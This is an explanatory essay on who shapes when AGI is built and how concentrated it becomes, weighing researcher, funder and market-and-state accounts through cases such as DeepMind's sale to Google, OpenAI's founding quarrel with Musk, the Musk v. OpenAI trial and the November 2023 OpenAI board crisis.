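# Who controls when AGI is built and how few hold it: researchers, funders, markets and states

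## What is in dispute, and three answers to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A few companies are trying to build one, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the West and DeepSeek in China. Companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability are called frontier companies. When AGI arrives, and how few organisations hold it then, matters to nearly everyone outside these companies. People who follow the industry closely disagree about who decides either. Some think the researchers do, and some think a small circle of wealthy backers does. A third group thinks competition and governments leave any one person or company little choice.

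The meaning of "AGI" has also been part of the bargaining. Under an earlier structure, OpenAI defined it as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and promised that licences to such a system would benefit its nonprofit and humanity, not its investors. According to AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. A company could meet either definition years before the other.

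### What a frontier company cannot do without

A frontier company needs researchers, capital, compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models) and legal permission to operate. *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings essay by a venture capitalist, relays one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The essay puts the cost of training a single model at hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The philosopher Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that a host government can block a product, or shut down work on more advanced models until the company meets safety and security standards.

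Anyone who can withhold one of these has some influence over the company, though how much varies a great deal. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) takes from labour economics a definition of bargaining power that fits all four: the ability to impose costs on the other side by failing to agree, while avoiding or absorbing one's own. A chip supplier with a queue of other customers loses little by refusing to sell, whereas a cloud company that has built data centres for a single client would be left with empty buildings. A researcher has leverage only while the company would struggle to find a replacement.

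### Timing and concentration

Timing is when a company reaches or releases a given level of AI capability. Concentration is how few organisations hold the most capable models and the means to build them. Pooling all the models and means in one organisation would increase concentration, but it may not bring AGI sooner.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers a merger of all Western projects. A merger would concentrate control, because one organisation would hold what several held before, and no rival would have the expertise or motive to expose its misconduct. Its effect on speed is unclear. Pooled compute would speed up development, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it, and China might respond by trying to slow the United States, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Forethought's researchers decline to say which effect is larger.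 In the formal model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises total speed, so a merger would slow development.

Timing can also change while the number of holders stays the same, as it would under a rule that delayed every company's next release by six months. Publishing a model's trained parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run it (known in the industry as "open weights") does roughly the reverse. It gives more people the model without changing when the capability arrived, though the data centres keep the same owners.

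### Votes, profits and getting one's way

Formal control is the legal right to decide, such as the right to appoint directors or to halt a release. Effective control is the ability to get one's way when others resist, with or without that legal right. Cash-flow rights are claims on a company's profits. They differ from both kinds of control, since a company can issue shares that entitle holders to profits but give them few or no votes.

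Take an invented company with 100 shares, whose shareholders elect every director by a simple majority of votes.

| Holder | Shares | Votes per share | Share of profits | Share of votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founder | 25 | 10 | 25% | 88% |
| Cloud company | 40 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| Staff and investment funds | 35 | 1 | 35% | 12% |

The cloud company is the largest shareholder, but the founder, who owns a quarter of the equity, appoints the whole board. Reporting only the equity percentages would therefore mislead readers about who controls the company.

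The table of votes could also mislead them. Suppose the founder orders a year's halt to training. The cloud company that rents the firm all its compute replies that it will give the capacity to a rival, and half the researchers, whose shares would lose value, say they will leave. The founder may well give in, despite still having 88% of the votes. Something like this happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board used its clear right to dismiss the chief executive but took him back within days.

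Two legal forms come up often because founders have hoped they would protect a mission against investors. One is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose stated in its charter. In Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic have incorporated, directors must balance that purpose with the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains why this duty binds directors less than it seems to. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth, can sue to enforce it, and courts do not second-guess a balance that directors struck with care and without a conflict of interest. The public therefore cannot make directors forgo profit, although the form allows them to. Bostrom counts lawsuits by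 foreign governments among the checks on such a company, but under the Delaware rule a government would first have to buy a large enough stake.

The other form is the nonprofit parent. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. Usually only the directors and the state's attorney general can sue over a breach of those duties. The nonprofit can own or control a for-profit subsidiary that sells equity to investors and gives some to staff, which is how OpenAI raised money after donations proved too small. The parent's board has very strong formal control because investors in the subsidiary cannot vote it out, but it may not be able to use that control against the people who supply the money, chips and labour.

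### The labour account

The labour account is that researchers' choices and incentives determine when AGI is built and how few hold it, because companies depend on researchers and cannot quickly find more. Belfield gave an early version after surveying six years of activism by AI researchers and other technology workers. He attributed their successes to a coherent shared culture and high demand for a small supply of talent. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and in June the company said it would not renew the contract. The same year, 50 researchers vowed to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, over a suspected autonomous-weapons project, and KAIST soon said it would not do such work.

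The Brookings essay makes the bolder claim that these workers may be the most powerful in modern history. It also concedes that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone, and that the companies' leaders control the budgets.

On this account, researchers prevail over managers and investors when the researchers are scarce and agree with one another. They exert influence through professional norms and collective refusal. Lovely recounts in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that Google DeepMind staff in Britain who voted to unionise in 2026 were considering "research strikes", in which they would withhold work likely to improve core products but continue with lesser updates. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers make a conditional pledge to pause, independently of their companies.

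Researchers who have power will not necessarily use it to slow things down. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post, argues that their power works against a pause. If a company paused, the people who work on its most capable models would lose their roles, and many could take their knowledge to a rival that had not paused. Managers who foresee this have a reason never to pause. A reader of the post added that employees paid in claims on future profits have even more reason to resist a pause, since it would shrink those claims. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter calls an employee, supplier or partner with that kind of stake a "superstakeholder", and blames superstakeholders for "amoral drift", the tendency of a company with a social mission to move towards profit under market pressure.

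Staff activism has achieved less recently than in the cases Belfield describes. Google dismissed 50 employees in 2024 after protests over a contract with the Israeli government, and staff letters in 2026 did not stop Google and OpenAI from agreeing to classified work for the Pentagon. Lovely, who wants researchers to use their leverage, thinks they can influence whether their employers sign such contracts but does not expect them to persuade those employers not to build AGI. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that some researchers also worry that AI will automate enough of their work to weaken their bargaining power.

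### The funder account

According to the funder account, a few wealthy backers determine when AGI is built and how few hold it, because they choose which organisations are founded and on what terms. AI Now Institute's *Generative AI Business Models* (2024) describes OpenAI as a corporate venture from the start, despite its nonprofit label, with seed money from technology billionaires, Amazon and leading venture capitalists.

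Timnit Gebru, an AI ethicist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, go further and say that the backers' beliefs matter as well as their money. They call these beliefs TESCREAL, an acronym for a bundle of ideologies that begins with transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves. A summary of their 2024 paper by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute names Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Altman, Dustin Moskovitz and others as sharing these ideologies or the vision of the future that goes with them. According to the summary, the group has contributed tens of billions of dollars to the bundle. Brennan asks in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* whether the label explains anything.

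The stronger version cannot predict who will win when two people who share the creed are in conflict. Musk and Altman are both on the list, and in 2024 Musk sued Altman and OpenAI for allegedly betraying the nonprofit's mission. The narrower claim, that whoever pays early gets to set terms, does not have this problem.

If this account is right, the backer should prevail over founders and staff in a conflict, especially when the company is short of cash and can't raise money elsewhere. The account probably fits the early years best, when models were cheap to build. Once a single model costs billions, fewer individuals can pay for it, and the backers are more likely to be large corporations with other businesses to protect.

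Its tools are investor terms (board seats, vetoes, caps on profit, conditions on the next instalment) and rules about who may own what. To spread control, Bostrom proposes AGI companies whose shares anyone in the world could buy, including foreign governments, up to perhaps 20% for any one country. Even so, ownership would be about as unequal as share ownership is today, which Bostrom puts at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 on the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything. Voting rules could undo much of the benefit. Bostrom's example includes ordinary shares with one vote each and a special class, possibly for founders, with 1,000 votes each. Someone who held 1% of the company's equity in special shares would have 91% of the votes if everybody else had ordinary shares. He says that votes should ideally be spread widely too. Otherwise the scheme would share out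 profits but leave control with the people who already have it.

### The market-and-state account

On the market-and-state account, much the same thing would happen at much the same time even if every chief executive, funder and star researcher were replaced. This is because companies that slow down lose out to their competitors, and only governments can change the conditions for all companies at once. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing consensus among the industry's leaders that a slowdown may soon be necessary and that no company can risk slowing down alone.

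In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace. According to the labour account, these employees hold power, yet they turned to a government. But 1,200 researchers acting together is also what we would expect if that account were right, so the letter alone does little to settle the dispute.

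Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that competition leaves so little choice. Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all say that AI poses a huge risk. She asks whether a pause would really fail to happen if the four of them decided on one together. She grants that China's leader would have to agree, but sees no proof that he would refuse. One reply is that executives keep their jobs only if their companies grow, so they could lose those jobs by trying to pause. Settling this would take an actual case in which the leaders jointly wanted to stop and investors, rivals or a government prevented them.

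An account that gives control to both markets and states has to say which wins when a government orders what the market penalises. Bostrom's list of what a host government can do suggests that the government wins. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, warns that governments often lack the power people attribute to them. The means of control in this account are regulation, treaties and antitrust law. Antitrust law can stop rivals from merging, but it may also make it risky for them to agree to slow down.

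### A test, and what it misses

A case supports an account only when the party it names got its way against someone else who had power over the outcome, wanted a different one and tried to get it. When two parties pushed for the same outcome, as staff and a large investor may, the case does not support either party's account over the other's.

Project Maven shows why it isn't enough to identify who won a conflict. Google's employees opposed their managers over this Pentagon contract and won, which clearly supports the labour account. But Palantir, a defence software company, then took over the contract, and the Pentagon got its system. The employees controlled what Google did but had much less effect on the rest of the industry. An analysis of each conflict should therefore also check whether the victory changed when AGI is built or how few hold it.

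The nine cases used here, from 2010 to 2026, are a skewed sample because they all became public, while companies settle most disagreements in private. The sample also misses parties so powerful that nobody dares to challenge them. A chief executive who is sure that investors would refuse a year's delay will not propose one, so an observer will see no sign of the investors' power, though they may be the strongest party in the company. Similarly, a manager might quietly drop a weapons bid because she expects employees to resign over it. Someone who wins a string of public fights may therefore be weaker than someone who never has to fight. The same few people and companies also appear in many of the cases, so the nine results amount to fewer than nine independent pieces of evidence.

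## DeepMind and OpenAI before 2020, when founders sought larger backers

DeepMind opened in London in 2010 and OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015, both with money from a few rich individuals. Within four years of opening, DeepMind sold itself to Google and OpenAI took an investment from Microsoft. In both deals the founders tried to limit what the new backer could do. AI research was still cheap in these early years, so the view that funders control when AGI is built should fit them best.

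### DeepMind's first investors and its sale

Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer, spent a year trying to get invited to speak at the Singularity Summit of August 2010. He wanted a minute with the investor Peter Thiel, who funded the conference, according to Hodson's 2019 magazine article *DeepMind and Google*, which draws on 25 mostly anonymous sources. The plan worked, and DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. At the previous year's summit, Thiel had said his biggest fear was that runaway machine intelligence would take too long to arrive. Both men wanted fast progress, so their partnership doesn't show who would have prevailed if they had disagreed about it.

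Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, and the early investors made a 5,000% return. Hassabis did not need the cash. Hodson reports that the company already had plenty and planned to pay for research by designing games.

Hassabis sold anyway, and he seems to have chosen Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough compute. According to a LessWrong review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book on Hassabis, Facebook offered more money, but Hassabis turned Mark Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg could not see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Elon Musk, already an investor in DeepMind, also bid and lost. The reviewer complains that Mallaby says little about why Musk lost, and that other sources conflict on whether Musk or Google promised more autonomy.

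DeepMind's early history doesn't fit well with the view that funders control when AGI is built. Peter Thiel's money got the company started, but by 2014 its co-founder Demis Hassabis was choosing among backers, and he turned down the highest offer.

### The promises Google made

In the year before the sale, DeepMind and Google signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. Under it, an Ethics Board would control the core technology if DeepMind ever created AGI. One of Hodson's sources described this as solid legal protection against Google. Another said that all three founders (Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman) sat on the board, whose membership DeepMind kept secret.

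The founders also wanted to keep their work away from the military. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentary on Hassabis's recent proposals, describes this as a condition of the sale and contrasts it with Google's 2026 agreement to let the US Department of War use its models for essentially any purpose, including autonomous weapons.

The first serious clash was over DeepMind's work with hospitals, which the Review Agreement did not cover because it applied to AGI, which did not yet exist. Suleyman, who led DeepMind's health division, wrote in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, and five days later news broke that DeepMind's would become part of it. The partner hospitals had three days' notice. DeepMind said that no contract had yet moved to Google and that none would without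 the hospitals' consent.

DeepMind Health also had an outside review panel. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he thought it was largely for show. He had asked Suleyman to give the panel the powers of non-executive directors, and several people told Hodson that Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this, and the panel's chairman defended its record. If the story is true, Suleyman was more willing to put binding checks on Google than to accept them himself.

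### Incomplete contracts, and why owners tend to win

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart published an economic theory of disputes of this kind in 1986, and Hart and John Moore extended it in 1990. The theory starts from the fact that nobody can write a contract covering every future event. When something comes up that the contract does not mention, the asset's owner decides what to do with it. Economists call this right "residual control". It is worth most when the other side needs the asset and cannot get a substitute.

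In the model, two parties first settle who owns what. They then put in work that no contract can specify, such as research whose results nobody can describe in advance. Later they bargain over the proceeds. Each has a fallback, meaning what it could earn if the talks collapsed. The usual assumption is that each party gets its own fallback plus half of whatever the deal adds. Call the value of the joint project V, the laboratory's fallback L and the cloud company's fallback C. Then:

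laboratory's share = L + ½ (V − L − C) = ½ (V + L − C)

Suppose V is 100, and whichever side owns the data centre could make 60 alone, while the other could make only 10.

| Owner of the data centre | L | C | Laboratory gets | Cloud company gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud company | 10 | 60 | 25 | 75 |
| Laboratory | 60 | 10 | 75 | 25 |

The laboratory does the same work in both rows, but it gets three times as much when it owns the machines.

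Ownership also affects how hard people work beforehand. Suppose the laboratory could do research that costs it 20 and adds 30 to the project's value, but only on that data centre. If the cloud company owns the machines, the laboratory's fallback stays at 10, so it gains only half of the 30. That 15 is less than the research costs, so the laboratory does not do it. If the laboratory owns the machines, its fallback rises by 30, so it gains the full 30 and does the research. Grossman and Hart conclude that ownership should go to the side whose effort matters more, where that effort cannot be specified in a contract.

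But nobody can own the researchers, and those who can easily leave and do the same work elsewhere have a good fallback, whoever owns the shares. Hart and Moore allow for this in their version, where an asset that is useless without a particular person should belong to that person.

Google owned all of DeepMind's shares and, as far as outsiders could tell, much of the hardware DeepMind used. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote that DeepMind had rented 5,000 graphics chips (GPUs) for AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, from Google Brain, a sister research group. He added that Brain's experiments apparently used up DeepMind's quotas. This is hearsay from a competitor, in an email published by OpenAI (2024). DeepMind's need for cash is better documented. It lost £282 million in 2017, and the £54 million it billed to companies in Alphabet, Google's parent, covered about a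 quarter of its staff costs.

Hassabis could fall back on his staff, many of whom felt closer to him than to Google. Hodson suggests that Google preferred keeping them at DeepMind to losing them to Facebook or Apple. Their loyalty, and the sympathy of Hassabis's boss, Google co-founder Larry Page, probably explain why Google left the research side alone for so long.

DeepMind's founders did not get what they wanted most, a change in ownership or something close to it. They had asked for a legal structure like those nonprofits use, arguing that no single company should control such powerful AI. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), which quotes the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that senior Google executives would fill most seats on the ethics board reviewing DeepMind's work. Google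 could decline the new agreement without breaking the 2014 contract.

Google's ownership then affected the pace of research. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023 to "significantly accelerate" progress (Alba and Love, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, 2023). Hassabis ran the combined unit until August 2026, when he moved from chief executive to chairman (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026).

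### OpenAI's billion dollars

Musk helped found OpenAI less than two years after Google bought DeepMind, which he had also tried to buy. In November 2015 Sam Altman proposed a nonprofit whose bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk doubted this structure and thought an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better.

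Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion because the smaller figure would look hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever others didn't give. He wrote in an email of 8 December, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. The pledge was therefore partly a way to recruit researchers, whom even the richest backer saw as the scarce resource.

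Most of the $1 billion pledged to OpenAI never arrived. According to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, or roughly $135 million in total, 13% or 14% of the pledge. Musk testified in 2026 that he had given $38 million, according to live coverage of the trial in *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026). He said that he had lost faith in the mission, and that his reputation had also been a contribution. Four years after the pledge, Fortune (2019) still described OpenAI as having "a $1 billion endowment".

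### The quarrel of 2017

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people, and that large computing clusters were useful but less important. But by June 2017 he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. A large cluster used to let a company run many experiments side by side, which helped little, so a university could keep up with Google. New methods had since let a single experiment use hundreds of chips, and he thought the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger.

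A month later he estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI had 600, and he wanted 5,000. These would cost at most $12 million to buy and another $5 million or $6 million to run for a year, which donors could afford. He also had "reason to believe" that the hardware to build AGI would ultimately cost less than $10 billion. That was an upper limit, but donors could not have paid anything close to it.

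That summer Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, but fell out over who would control it. Musk's go-between, Shivon Zilis, told Brockman that Musk would barely move from his demand for 50% to 60% of the equity. Musk also wanted to be chief executive, and proposed a board to which he would appoint four directors and the other founders three, so that he would "unequivocally have initial control". His influence would fall to about 25% as the board grew to 16. His wealth manager registered the new company on 15 September.

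Five days later Sutskever and Brockman backed out. Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that once the company was on track to AGI it would be much more important than any individual, and that he might then decide to keep his control, whatever he intended now. Their reasoning resembles Grossman and Hart's. The founders expected their threat to leave to weaken as the company succeeded, so they did not want to give away the residual rights while they could still bargain with it. Musk answered within ten minutes that he had had enough and would pay for nothing more until they committed to staying with the nonprofit.

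By then Musk had already stopped his regular donations. According to a deposition, he made his last quarterly payment, of $5 million, in May 2017. Altman testified that OpenAI was left running "on a shoestring", according to live coverage in *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026). Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs. In November Brockman noted Musk's complaint that he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash. Thiel had supplied the same share of DeepMind's first £2 million.

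Musk then suggested folding OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, but his cofounders refused. In January 2018 he told them OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and in February he left. OpenAI said at the time that his departure would remove a potential conflict of interest with Tesla, and that he would keep donating and advising.

Musk, the biggest donor, had cut off his funding, threatened to build a rival and lost to three people with much less money. This seems to clearly support the labour account. According to notes from a meeting that November, Altman said he would like to keep Musk involved but cared more that Brockman and Sutskever were motivated. He was ready to work out a for-profit if they would be unhappy in a nonprofit.

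Defenders of the funder account can reply that Musk was replaceable. In their view, a backer prevails when the company cannot get money elsewhere, and OpenAI could get some. In 2018 it raised just under $50 million from Hoffman, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, Amazon's cloud division and others. This was just under half of its $100 million target, but it was enough for OpenAI to survive.

### The capped-profit company

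In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit partnership controlled by the nonprofit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. DeepMind's early investors made about 50 times their money, so a cap like OpenAI's would not have reduced their returns. OpenAI kept the cap until its restructuring in 2025.

Fortune explained the change as OpenAI's leaders have ever since: many rival laboratories belonged to companies with enormous cloud businesses and did not pay market rates for computer time, whereas a nonprofit did. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier.

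Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, but Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI left formal control with the nonprofit's board, on which Microsoft had no seat. OpenAI could also choose its computing supplier at first. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he was arranging to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. An exclusive contract gradually removes that choice, because the customer builds its systems around one supplier's machines. Grossman, Hart and Moore's theory suggests that when a charity has the right to govern OpenAI and Microsoft owns the computers, there will be trouble over anything the two have not agreed in advance.

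### Musk v. OpenAI

A donor has a much weaker position than an investor because a gift carries no shares or residual rights. Musk, who had donated to OpenAI, sued in 2024 to claim some rights retroactively. He argued that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business, and that Microsoft had aided and abetted the breach.

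The trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 18 May, nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The cut-off dates for his three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), and the jurors found that any harm to him came before those dates. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it as the court's own and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026) explains that the claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the charitable-trust claim.

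The court therefore never ruled on whether the founders had violated their donors' trust. The jurors also did not decide OpenAI's argument that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. DW reports that the judge thought an appeal would be difficult because when the time to sue ran out is a question of fact, and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. An appeal that made headlines in July 2026 was in a separate trade-secrets case that Musk's company xAI brought against OpenAI.

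The exhibits are more useful than the verdict, although both sides quoted them selectively. Musk's lawyers cited a September 2017 call in which he wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially" philanthropic. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes fuller notes, in which he is at the same time planning to move from a nonprofit to some kind of corporation.

In his journal for November 2017, Brockman wrote of Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that converting the nonprofit without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI says the second remark expressed a worry about accepting Musk's terms and then going back on them, which Brockman and Sutskever never did. This reading is plausible. They did set up a for-profit without Musk 16 months later, but he had quit by then and had turned down equity in it.

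The documents make it fairly certain that by mid-2017 everyone involved wanted a for-profit, that Musk wanted to run it, and that the others came to want it free of him. It is harder to tell how much of this was greed. Musk said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Sutskever and Brockman admitted to him that the thought of a financial return in two or three years had stopped them from pressing him about control.

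Nobody in the published emails proposes going more slowly. Brockman comes closest in a January 2018 message to Musk, where he says that OpenAI is not willing to destroy the world in a close race. In the same message, he calls for a massive data centre, custom chips and 900 staff by the end of 2020.

### Whether backers set the pace

OpenAI's leaders say the cost of compute left them no alternative to a for-profit. That claim helps them answer the charge that they looted a charity, and their own documents don't fully support it. In November 2017, Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million over the next year, and added that more money would not speed up the work at that point. In December 2018, three months before the capped-profit company appeared, Altman told Musk that OpenAI probably had enough cash for about two years, even with aggressive growth.

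OpenAI was thus not about to run out of money when it sought billions, and neither was DeepMind when it sold. Both sets of founders were planning for what it would cost, several years later, to be first or close to it. A laboratory content to stay well behind Google could have carried on with donations. Rising costs made larger backers necessary only because the founders had already decided to race, and just a few very large companies could pay for that.

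The funder account explains timing poorly in these two cases. Thiel, Musk, Google and Microsoft all wanted faster progress, and so did the people they paid. Money from a large company surely brought some results forward, but DeepMind had several bidders, and OpenAI might have found another cloud company if Microsoft had said no. The account better explains who was in charge afterwards. Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 determined who would decide the lab's future in 2021, regardless of what Hassabis's staff thought of him.

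Competition with Google explains more of the timing. Musk repeatedly brought up Google in his emails, and Sutskever judged OpenAI's needs against Google's chips. But the individuals also mattered. If Sutskever and Brockman had accepted Musk's terms, he alone would have controlled OpenAI from the start, at least for a time.

### One more competitor

DeepMind's sale to Google put two of the strongest research groups of the day inside one company, and fear of such concentration helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman reminded Musk that he was afraid Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship", and said that they were too. OpenAI made the field less concentrated, and so did the quarrel with Musk, which eventually led him to found xAI in 2023.

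If Musk had won control of OpenAI in 2017, Google would still have faced a rival, run by him. His defeat changed who ran the second laboratory and, some years later, led to a third. If the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is right that more firms increase total speed, people who set out to stop one company from monopolising AGI probably also brought AGI closer.

The ownership of compute changed much less. OpenAI was a new organisation, but it trained its models in the data centres of Microsoft, a long-established company. New companies may also continue to depend on their founders' former employers for money. When Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and several colleagues left in August 2026 to start a company, Axios reported that Google would invest in it.

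## OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed its chief executive

By the autumn of 2023 Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion to OpenAI and held 49% of its for-profit company, but still had no seat on the nonprofit board that controlled the company. In a notice, OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Brockman chaired the six-member board, whose other members were Altman, Sutskever and three outsiders: Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley, a management scientist at the RAND Corporation. The directors apparently owned little or no equity in the company (Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*).

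### From Friday to Wednesday

Sutskever had spent months gathering evidence against Altman, according to *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026), a report from the Musk trial. He wrote a memo telling the board that Altman set executives against one another and showed a "consistent pattern of lying", and he confirmed this in court, according to Fortune (2026).

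At noon on Friday 17 November, all the other directors except Brockman told Altman in a video call that they had removed him as chief executive and as a director. They also took Brockman off the board, and he quit as the company's president. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before. In its public statement, the board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

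Microsoft publicly said it remained committed to OpenAI while privately pressing for Altman's return. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital led other investors in the same effort, and OpenAI's senior managers negotiated with the board alongside Altman. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission.

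On Sunday 19 November the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati. In a memo to staff, the board said it stood firmly by its decision to dismiss Altman. Within hours Microsoft announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join it, with the two men leading a new AI research team. It also assured every OpenAI employee of a job.

On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it. Sutskever had helped remove Altman three days earlier and now said publicly that he regretted doing so.

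The staff also had money at stake. They owned equity that they had rarely been able to sell. Outside investors were now pulling out of deals to buy it and considering valuing it at zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. Thrive completed a purchase of employees' shares in February 2024, at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. The chapter gives this as a rise of nearly 300%, but it is about 176%. An employee whose shares were worth $1 million at the old price could expect almost $2.8 million if the sale went ahead, and perhaps nothing if the company fell apart.

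OpenAI dates the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman to 21 November, and the news was out by the next day. D'Angelo stayed on the board, the other directors who had dismissed Altman left, and two new directors joined. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings but later gave it up because of antitrust concerns.

### A breakdown in trust

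The new board had the law firm WilmerHale investigate the dismissal, but OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between the old board and Altman. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024), the firm ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development and OpenAI's finances as causes. It found that the directors had the right to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct did not require it. It also found that they had acted hurriedly, without warning the people most affected or hearing Altman's side. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) reports that Bret Taylor, the new chairman, said the old directors had acted in good faith and had not foreseen some of the instability that followed.

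WilmerHale reported to directors who had gained their seats through the settlement it was examining, and outsiders cannot check the summary against the full report. Still, former directors' later statements mostly agree with the summary about the cause of the dismissal. Toner and McCauley responded in March 2024 that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". In 2026 Toner testified that no single incident had led to the dismissal, and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board. According to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk-OpenAI feud*, McCauley testified that the directors had little confidence that they were getting the information they needed, and that the stakes were about to rise.

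But distrust of Altman and worries about safety are hard to separate. Murati said in her deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and that he was not telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). The directors also complained that they had learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. A board that cannot believe what its chief executive says about safety reviews has a safety problem, even if no particular product has worried it. Most of this testimony comes from a lawsuit in which Musk's lawyers wanted to discredit Altman. Altman mostly answered that he was unaware of the accusations or asked to see the specific testimony.

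### Amoral drift

Oliver Hart's work with Grossman and Moore explains why owners tend to win disputes that contracts leave open. In 2017, he and Luigi Zingales published a theory of how companies lose their good intentions, which they called "amoral drift". They argued against Milton Friedman's view that companies should pursue only profit, objecting that avoiding harm is often cheaper than repairing it. Not burning coal, for example, costs less than cleaning the air afterwards. Shareholders who dislike pollution may therefore want their company to give up some profit.

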